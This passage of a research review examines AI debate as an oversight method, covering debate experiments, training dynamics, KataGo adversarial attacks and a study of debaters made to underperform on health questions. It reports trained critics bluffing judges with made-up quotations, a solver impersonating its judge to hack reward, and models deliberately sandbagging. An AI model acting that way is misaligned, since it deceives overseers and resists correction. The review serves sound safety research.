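| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
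|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
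| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Elasky and colleagues also reported plain accuracy, in reply to a commenter who worried that macro-F1 favours judges with balanced verdicts. On accuracy, the same five gains were significant but smaller, ranging from 2.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics to 10.9 for the Opus pair.

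The results depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate gained 15 to 19 points in both logic rows and for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 5 points for the same pair on mathematics. In the other four rows, the difference ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 5. So the gpt-oss pair succeeded on mathematics because consultancy made the judge worse, since the judge did about as well with no arguments as with debate. A developer whose alternative is a judge who sees no arguments would have benefited from debate only with the three strongest pairings.

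The first version of the post by Elasky and colleagues describes a case in which a gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that worked for every input from 1 upwards but failed at 0. The critic correctly pointed this out. The judge then drew up a table of checks, in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special case for 0, and confidently accepted the program.

This kind of failure would also undermine debate training. The critic lost with an argument that should have won, so reinforcement learning would have taught it to argue differently. The best strategy always depends on the judge, and if the judge is weaker than the minimum debate requires, that strategy may have little to do with finding real errors.

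It is unclear where the floor lies, or even whether it is a property of the judge. On code, the three judges could solve 52.0%, 59.0% and 65.2% of the problems themselves, and debate's gains over consultancy were −0.2, +1.4 and +14.0 points. The floor cannot simply be skill at the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still benefited greatly, far below the threshold of around 60% that the code results suggest. The debaters also got stronger across the code pairings, solving 65.2%, 67.7% and 73.7% of the problems (Qwen3.5-35B was the debater in the first pairing and the judge in the third). Since no comparison changed the judge alone, the results could reflect the judge's ability, the critic's ability or the difference between them.

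### How the claims changed

The first version of the post covered only code and logic and reported gains in three of five pairings. Elasky and colleagues explained the gains mainly by the critic's skill relative to the judge's and by whether the judge checked the critic's claims. They introduced the capability threshold in a summary they added after readers said the original undersold the work. The June version opens with the threshold and adds the mathematics results.

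The revised version also gives a less favorable picture of the judges. The first version reported that judges in the three successful pairings verified the answer in 91% to 100% of debates, compared with 31% and 53% in the other two, but it counted only debates in which the judge reached the right verdict. The revised version separates cases by whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pair, one of the successful ones, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting the critic's claims without checking them, which works because the critic is usually right. They caution that critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which would lower the judge's score anyway.

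The new mathematics results deserve some caution too. In the first version, Elasky and colleagues called mathematics problems graded by their final answer a "near miss" as a test of debate, because models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic can then expose a real flaw in the argument for a correct answer. The problems in the June version also have easily scored final answers, so this may affect their results too.

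If judges mostly defer to the critic, the experiment shows the value of an honest second opinion more than the value of debate. The critic was free to agree and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. One commenter said the setup sounded more like a scaffolded grader than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They measured judge accuracy but did not report win rates between debaters or estimate best play. The evidence for a floor is still useful because it shows that a judge can make good arguments worthless, but it has little bearing on whether a model trained to win would use its best arguments.

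### What training does to the debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed unchanged during training.

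One model solved a problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and also trained her directly on the true answers.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by writing comments that impersonated it. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The sustained accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training. However, some of the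 delay in exploitation may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

A level self-play win rate does not show whether the players are still improving, so the study also paired each Alice with Bobs from slightly earlier and later in training, about 5% of the run in either direction, and did the same for each Bob. Later Alices did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later Bobs did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling between strategies.

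This is useful evidence for the local convergence that the safety case requires. It does not show that the players had reached their best play, because each player's opponent was a closely related model from the same training run and could have had the same weaknesses.

Another experiment suggests that Bob had abilities that debate training left unused. Bob's reward had levelled off early, so the researchers trained him separately against a frozen Alice, with access to the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but progress was slow when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or gave too noisy a signal. A critic may therefore be able to recognise errors without being able to convince the judge of them. It is unknown how large this gap is in the actual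 debate game, because there Bob is rewarded for opposing Alice whether or not she is right.

Playing to win also made Bob less honest. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers now think judge exploitation is probably the default in debate training. They prevented it with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The critic that wrote at length won more often and was almost certainly closer to best play than the one that wrote briefly, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

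To test how the judge's strength affected training, they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing, including made-up quotations from Alice's solution. Adding a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The third turn made no difference with the normal judge. This comparison isolates the judge's effect better than changing the debater and judge together, but it used only one debater model.

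Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result with a similar design, in work that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes as concurrent. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with either Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the debater model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

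The proposer improved while the verdicts got worse, which can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Most correct solutions lose, but their average reward is still four times that of incorrect ones, so training favours accuracy. The accuracy of the trained model's own answers is therefore a separate measure from judge accuracy, and it does not show that the critic is playing honestly or well.

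The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the problems used. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its dataset before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The order of turns may also have mattered, since the critic spoke last in the longer debates of Wells and colleagues, whereas Alice spoke last in Google DeepMind's three-turn debates. If so, whether an extra turn helps depends on who gets it, and a developer could not assume that a result about "more rounds" in one protocol applies to another.

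### Searching for a better critique

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to approximate them more cheaply in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Without changing the models, they sampled many outputs from each one and selected those that did best with the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and the judges were three weaker open-weight models. The main experiments covered 28 questions on programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs.

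For each question they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and recorded how likely the judge was to accept the solution after each critique. An optimised critic draws several of these critiques and uses the one that lowers this probability most. An optimised proposer draws several solutions and uses the one that holds up best against the critic. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and the proposer draws n of them with replacement, the chance that it uses the solution with rank r is

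P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

A proposer that draws 10 times from 50 solutions has an 18% chance of selecting the best one, compared with 2% for a proposer that draws once. Increasing the number of draws therefore strengthens the proposer smoothly without retraining it, and the researchers can strengthen the critic separately.

Optimising the proposer against a judge with no critic raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented this. Optimising that critic as well made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

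This does not establish that prompted critics are already close to their best play, because the researchers measured whether a better critic made the proposer more accurate, not how much a better critic could win. They also say that their sampling was too noisy to detect small improvements and that stronger optimisation might give a different answer. By contrast, in Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debate training with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and its researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

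One of Arcadia's programming examples shows how far an ordinary critique can fall short of a better one from the same model. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk on a tree. The first critique tried and failed to find a case where the formula was wrong, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The second claimed to have found such a case, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. In the exploitability calculation, a critic that used the first critique therefore scored at least 0.59 below the best it could have done on that question.

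The winning critique was right that the formula fails, but it gave a false reason. It took a tree with two branches of length one and claimed that the walk needs 4 steps on average, while the formula gives 6. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first leaf and then an average of four to reach the other. The critique still completely convinced the judge. Even on programming questions, searching for the critique that wins most reliably will sometimes turn up one that is confidently stated but wrong.

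The search, like retraining an opponent, gives only a lower bound on how much a debater could improve, because fifty samples will not include critiques the model never produces.

### From better verdicts to the next model

A developer would like to argue that stronger debaters have led to better verdicts so far, so the next model will compete well. The studies differ in what evidence they could contribute to this argument.

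| Study | Debaters | How debater strength varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Prompted | 23 setups using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral | Judge accuracy; win rate between debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Prompted | Five setups, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 | Judge accuracy; debater Elo ratings |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained | Before and after self-play training | Judge accuracy |
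| Elasky and colleagues | Prompted | Debater and judge changed together | Judge accuracy, mainly as macro-F1 |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Trained | Stages of one training run | Judge reliability; accuracy of answers; win rate between stages |
| Wells and colleagues | Trained | Stages of one training run | Judge accuracy; accuracy of answers |
| Arcadia Alignment | Prompted, with search | Three models; number of samples searched | Accuracy of answers; win rate before the judge |

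Very little of this variation is between model generations. Khan and colleagues used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of the variation in strength came from letting the same model choose among more samples. Kenton and colleagues covered one step within the Gemini Pro line. Each trained debater improved within a single training run with a fixed judge, which shows the effect of more training but not of a more capable starting model. Arcadia's three debaters come from different companies and do not form a sequence.

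Developers would probably have each model judge its successor in practice, and the pairing closest to this is Opus 4.6 debaters with an Opus 4.5 judge. Debate worked well in that pairing, but one pairing is not enough to show a trend, and repeating it for the next generation would change the judge as well as the debaters.

A capability floor makes a fitted line particularly unreliable. Elasky and colleagues tested three code pairings. If a developer had tested only the two weaker ones, a straight line through their gains, plotted against the judge's own solve rate, would have predicted a gain of 2.8 points for the third. The actual gain was 14.0. A line through the two stronger pairings predicts a gain of 44 points for a judge that solves 80% of the problems, which is impossible if consultancy still scores about 0.69, because macro-F1 cannot exceed 1. The true curve may well rise and then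 fall, since a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. Even the 14-point gain is uncertain, as Elasky and colleagues report that it shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Reversals can be worse, because the early data point in the wrong direction. In Wells and colleagues' longer debates with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply only after the first 50 training steps. A developer who had stopped there would have had no reason to expect the fall. A more capable model might learn the same tricks sooner, or be able to use them from the start.

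Better data of the same kind would still leave a gap in the inference, because good verdicts are evidence of competition only if competition produced them. The prompted critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues improved verdicts without competing. A developer could look for withheld arguments by rewarding the model for classifying answers correctly and comparing its accuracy with how many of the same errors it raises in debate. The Google DeepMind researchers did something similar with Bob. This comparison would work only if the model tried equally hard at classification, and nobody has yet published one across several generations of debaters.

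## Board-game programs: predictable strength and hidden weaknesses

Board games have provided the best tests so far of whether the results of weak players predict the results of strong ones. The rules are fixed, nobody disputes who won, and for some games a computer can work out perfect play. Researchers have found that playing strength rises predictably with compute and model size, but also that a Go program far stronger than any human loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

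### Predicting strength from smaller boards and models

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On each board size, the best rating achieved by any training run rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. A 500-point lead means an expected score of about 95%.

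*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the slope was the same on every board. With a fixed amount of compute, performance fell predictably as the board got larger. Jones could therefore use experiments on small boards, which took little compute, to predict results on larger ones. A debate developer would like to make a similar prediction, since the new model will be stronger than the old ones and face harder questions.

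Hex also allows models to be compared with perfect play. Elo ratings normally measure players only relative to each other, but Jones used the program MoHex as a perfect player and set its rating at zero. A model rated 1,000 points lower should score about 0.3% against a perfect player, and on Jones's trend it would need roughly 100 times as much compute to catch up. The trend has to stop at zero because no player can do better than perfect play.

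Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar trends in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They varied the width of the network's hidden layers from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times with different random seeds. When the agents had enough training for compute not to be the bottleneck, the expected score of agent i against agent j depended on their parameter counts, N:

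expected score of i = 1 / (1 + (N_j / N_i)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%. The same formula holds for training compute when each agent's network is the best size for its compute. For compute, α was 0.55 in both games, so an agent with ten times as much as its opponent has an expected score of 78%.

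If both laws hold, the best network size should grow with compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, and Neumann and Gros found that the best agents fit this prediction. But the exponents can differ between games. Neumann and Gros calculate that Jones's Hex results correspond to a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice their own, and they do not know why. A debate developer could use the same form of law but would have to measure the exponent in debates.

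In Connect Four, the trend flattened only once the agents were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which left them almost no room to improve.

The trend broke for a different reason in the board game Oware. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. A large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the largest networks must have played below their capacity. Neumann and Gros suspect the cause was the input format, which gave the number of seeds in each pit as integers. They had seen the same problem in a toy game, and it went away when a new network had to beat the current one before it could generate training data. An ordinary training problem can therefore make a model play well below its capacity without any intention to hold back, and a curve fitted to the smaller models would not predict this.

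They also tried to predict playing strength from loss, using Connect Four positions labelled by the solver. As model size increased, the agents' error in estimating who would win fell and then rose again, even though their ratings improved. Loss therefore predicted playing strength poorly, even in a game where the right answers are known exactly.

Neumann and Gros recognised that their ratings could mislead if all the agents used a restricted set of strategies. To test this, they made players of many strengths by adding randomness to the solver's choices. They then recalculated the ratings without any games between two trained agents, and the exponent hardly changed. This is good evidence that the trend did not arise from the agents playing only others like themselves. It is weaker evidence against exploitable flaws because, as the paper acknowledges, the solver-based players all share one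 strategy. Even a perfect player chooses its moves assuming good replies, but an objectively bad move may work better against an opponent that mishandles the resulting position.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. Its neural network is competitive with top professionals even when it picks moves without looking ahead. KataGo normally does look ahead, and its strength then depends on how many search steps, called "visits", it makes before each move.

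*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would almost never beat a superhuman player, so its first opponents were early versions of KataGo playing without search. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

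Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well to end the game. The scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

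The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

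Human amateurs beat the adversary, but its strategy was general enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

*Approximate exploitability* had applied much the same test to a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits. The test therefore works on more than one program. It also finds weaknesses that ordinary play does not. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

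An adversary that beat the newest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a still earlier one. An adversary trained against that early version did poorly against both later ones. A developer who tests a new debater only with the opponent that beat its predecessor could therefore get a reassuring result just because the new debater has a different weakness.

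### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

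Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. Separately, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolutional networks judge groups of stones too locally. None of the repairs held up against newly trained adversaries.

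| Program | Repair | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training that included cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of the same | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of the same | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
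| Hardened KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the share in the top row at 14%, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's adversary has such a high share because the transformer itself had little training.)

Extrapolating the exploitability of KataGo's official versions would have produced a badly wrong forecast. The best adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 47% after the first repair, a trend that would have brought it near zero within a year, but the next two measurements were 65% and 75%. The adversary for the May 2024 version needed only about 290 GPU-days of training beyond the one from May 2023. The apparent improvement therefore depended heavily on which adversary was attacking. The figures do not prove that KataGo was becoming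 more exploitable, since each adversary was trained differently and each win rate is only a lower bound.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each hardened version quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time when given enough search. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, even the new adversaries did relatively poorly, which could have suggested that the defence was working. But the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the hardened versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the versions from those three rounds were no more robust than the last one, and that their adversaries had got stuck during training. A debate developer who measured a small gap in one of those rounds would have had false evidence of near-equilibrium play.

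The repairs did make attacks harder. Another adversary was trained separately against the final hardened version, using less than 5% of that version's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. However, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them in their experiment.

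Hardening made KataGo much harder to exploit with the known attacks, but it also made the program worse at ordinary Go. The original version, which loses 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary, beat the hardened one 66% of the time, a difference of about 115 Elo points. A developer who compared the two by rating alone would have picked the version more vulnerable to those attacks.

The transformer was vulnerable too, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Playing an opponent of the same strength that reasons the same way may lead a model to explore little, so that both settle into a local equilibrium. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues has to exclude this possibility when it moves from a local equilibrium to a global one.

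*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* finds that the frequencies of positions in AlphaZero's games follow Zipf's law, with a few positions very common and most rare. It also discusses a theory that language models learn the most frequent tasks first. If game programs learn in the same way, their ratings could rise steadily as they master common positions, while they remain weak in positions that self-play rarely reaches. An adversary would do best to steer the game towards those rare positions. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for KataGo's weaknesses.

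Searches that use less compute might uncover more of these weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations that a fixed player handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them. Such a method could supply a wider range of attacks to train against.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has played, whereas exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could face, which may not exist yet. A player can therefore have a smooth rating curve and still be far from equilibrium. KataGo wins half its games against a copy of itself, but the cyclic adversary beats it in 97.3% of games. The difference between these win rates puts KataGo's exploitability at at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5.

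Elo ratings cannot represent these results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would by itself put it about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it below them, and they are below KataGo. In a large pool of ordinary players, one such opponent would hardly change KataGo's rating, so the upward trend would look as smooth as before.

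The KataGo results show that it is not safe to assume a particular strong player is hard to exploit, despite two earlier reasons to hope so. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles like this one become rarer in real games as skill increases.

*Approximate exploitability* also includes Leduc poker, a simplified card game small enough for researchers to compute exactly how much an agent would lose to the best possible opponent. A trained agent lost an average of 0.72 chips per game to a strong opponent, but would have lost about 2.4 to the best possible one. This made it slightly more exploitable than a player that chose its moves at random.

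Exploitability alone is also an incomplete measure. A strong chess player who can be beaten by one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. *Approximate exploitability* therefore suggests also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Tseng and colleagues define a similar measure as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this figure, because somebody might find an attack that needs less compute.

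### From Go to debate

The KataGo results are relevant to debate because both involve self-play in a zero-sum game. They are a strong counterexample to the idea that self-play will reach an approximate global equilibrium once the players are good enough. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should also have been a relatively easy case, because its programs are far better than humans and an attacker has few legal moves. A Go player has at most 362 options on any turn, including passing. A debater with 100 words has vastly more, so a retrained opponent can try a much smaller share of the possible strategies.

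A debate judge can be wrong about who won, which is an important difference from Go, where the rules settle it. If a retrained debater starts to win 90% of its debates, it may have found a weakness in its opponent or a way to mislead the judge. The closest parallel in Go to misleading the judge is the adversary that won by passing, since it relied on a scoring rule that counted stones human players would normally treat as dead. The two problems have different remedies, so a developer would have to read the debates to find out which weakness the retrained debater was exploiting.

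A weakness that both players share also has different consequences in Go and in debate. If two copies of KataGo both misjudge rings of stones, neither gains an advantage and the game still has a legitimate winner, but when two debaters overlook the same kind of false claim, the judge may accept a wrong answer. A safety case for debate therefore has to address shared weaknesses even if the debater never faces a specially trained opponent after deployment.

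A developer also has no perfect debater to anchor ratings to, whereas Jones could anchor Hex ratings to perfect play. Go has no perfect player either, but people can see where KataGo goes wrong. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can make the right decisions against their attacks on KataGo virtually every time. But when people cannot answer a research question themselves, they may be unable to tell whether a debater has missed a decisive objection.

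A Go program has no motive to lose. KataGo mishandles cyclic positions because it has not learned to play them, and more training on those positions helps. Similar training might not work on a debater that deliberately holds back. The scaling trends in Hex and Connect Four come entirely from players with no motive to lose, so they provide no evidence about whether a more capable debater will keep trying to win.

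In the Go experiments, the adversaries used much smaller networks than KataGo and were poor players in general, but they still exposed a serious weakness in it. This is encouraging for debate because a developer might be able to train a weaker, trusted model to attack a stronger debater, without relying on the stronger model to attack a copy of itself at full strength. It is unclear how well this would work, because the cyclic adversary needed more than 2,200 GPU-days of training in a game with instant, exact scoring, and a weak language model may be unable to understand the arguments it has to attack.

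## Debaters made to hold back during training

A debater, unlike a Go program, might already have a habit of holding back on certain topics before debate training begins. In *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate* (September 2026), Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested whether the training removes such a habit. They gave language models a habit of underperforming on health questions, trained them in debates, and measured how quickly it faded. It faded slowly in both experiments, though for different reasons. Their account of how training removes such habits also implies that a more capable debater may be harder to correct.

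### A critic that accepts lies about health

One experiment reduces debate to a single exchange. A proposer answers a multiple-choice exam question from the MMLU dataset and lies half the time. A critic says whether it agrees, and a judge rewards the critic. Training updates only the critic, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had prepared it to accept whatever the proposer claimed about health while still criticising claims on other subjects. They kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so a critic that accepted a lie could usually have identified it as false, much like a debater that withholds a winning rebuttal.

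The judge in most of the runs was a simple rule whose reliability the researchers could set. It gave the critic 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except that when the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge withheld the point only with probability c. Accepting such a lie therefore earned 1 − c points on average, which is 0 under a perfect judge (c = 1) and 0.9 when c = 0.1. Rejecting the lie always earned the full point, so honest criticism was the best strategy under every judge. Rejecting every claim would have lost the critic the point on the half of the proposer's claims that were true.

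Before this training, the critic caught 8% of lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. The researchers then trained it for 6,380 steps. Under the perfect judge, its last three scores were 58%, 64% and 74%, and it was still improving when training stopped. Each score comes from only about 54 questions and has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, but the scores suggest that a perfect judge would eventually have removed the habit. A control model without the habit had levelled off near 90% long before. A developer who stopped training at that point would have left much of the habit in place.

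Weaker judges slowed the correction further, and the gap between the prepared critic and the control grew steadily as c fell. Two language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well as an artificial judge that penalised the same share of accepted lies, or slightly worse. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a language model may keep making its mistakes on the same questions, so that on some questions the critic is never penalised for accepting a lie.

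A theoretical result helps to explain the slowdown. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether an unreliable grader changes where reinforcement learning ends up or only how fast it gets there. Their answer depends on J, the probability that the grader rewards a correct answer minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. If J is above zero, training should still reach the same end point, but more slowly. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

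dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. For lies about health, the judge rewards a correct verdict with probability 1 and a wrong one with probability 1 − c, so J is simply c. The critic started at p = 0.92. At that point, the equation predicts that progress is 3.7 times slower with c = 0.5 than with a perfect judge, and about 11 times slower with c = 0.1. These figures are rough, because the theory assumes a slightly different training algorithm and the same p on every question. But they do show how a judge that still favours honesty could leave most of the habit intact at the end of a run of ordinary length.

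Lowering c makes the penalty for accepting lies both smaller on average and less predictable, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty probably matters more. They mention that in unfinished follow-up work, a deterministic evaluator that never penalises a fixed set of inputs also delayed recovery. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that less accurate verdicts slowed training in debaters that had not been made to hold back.

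### Self-play with a topic to avoid

The other experiment is closer to the training that a safety case would rely on. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, debated itself. It started out giving wrong answers on every subject, so the researchers could watch training restore its accuracy. Throughout training, its instructions were to hold back on health questions (about 14% of the total) and to answer normally on everything else. The proposer defended an answer, the critic replied with the answer it preferred, and both could change their answers in later rounds. The judge was either a check against the true answer or another Qwen3 model, and the rewards were zero-sum.

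Accuracy on the other subjects climbed back towards the level of the unaltered model, while accuracy on health recovered much more slowly. If accuracy had recovered on neither group of questions, the training method itself would have been at fault. Longer debates slowed the recovery on health considerably and on the other subjects slightly. The choice of judge made little difference, unlike in the critic experiment.

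This looked like a success for the debaters' attempt to hold back, but they were bad at it. They often gave away why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. The researchers had suspected collusion, since every extra turn gives the debaters another chance to settle on the same wrong answer. But the debaters agreed with each other less often on health than on other subjects. Another possibility was that a longer debate makes it harder for training to work out which step earned the reward, as the reward arrives only at the end. That could account for the slight slowdown on the other subjects, but probably not for the much larger one on health. (Wells and colleagues also found that longer debates could make things worse, with no instruction to hold back.)

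Their preferred explanation is "generalisation splitting", in which improvements on one group of questions stop carrying over to another. A model that relearns how to answer history and chemistry questions would normally get better at health questions too, but the instruction to hold back on health seems to have prevented this.

To test the idea, the researchers changed the share of health questions in training, both with and without the instruction.

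| Health questions in training | With the instruction to hold back on health | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at the same, fairly slow rate | Both recover quickly |
| None | Health barely improves | Both recover quickly |

Without the instruction to hold back on health, the mix of training questions made no difference, and a model that never saw a health question in training recovered on health almost as well as on the subjects it practised. With the instruction, the model improved on each group of questions only to the extent that it trained on that group. At the usual mix, the other subjects had about six times as many debates as health, so health fell behind. When the shares were equal, the gap disappeared, even though the debaters were still told to hold back on health.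 This is strong evidence that the gap came from a lack of transfer, because debaters that were successfully holding back should have stayed behind on health however many health questions they saw.

Brown and colleagues suggest an intuitive reason. On a health question, the model first reasons about its instruction to hold back. The rest of its reasoning then takes place in a context that training on other subjects never covered, so what it learned from that training does not apply. An unusual opening does not seem to be enough to cause this, since the researchers did not see the same effect when they had the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions normally. They suspect that the answer has to depend on the earlier reasoning in some way, but they cannot say precisely how. They see the closest known case in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), where a behaviour tied to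 a hidden trigger survived safety training on inputs without the trigger.

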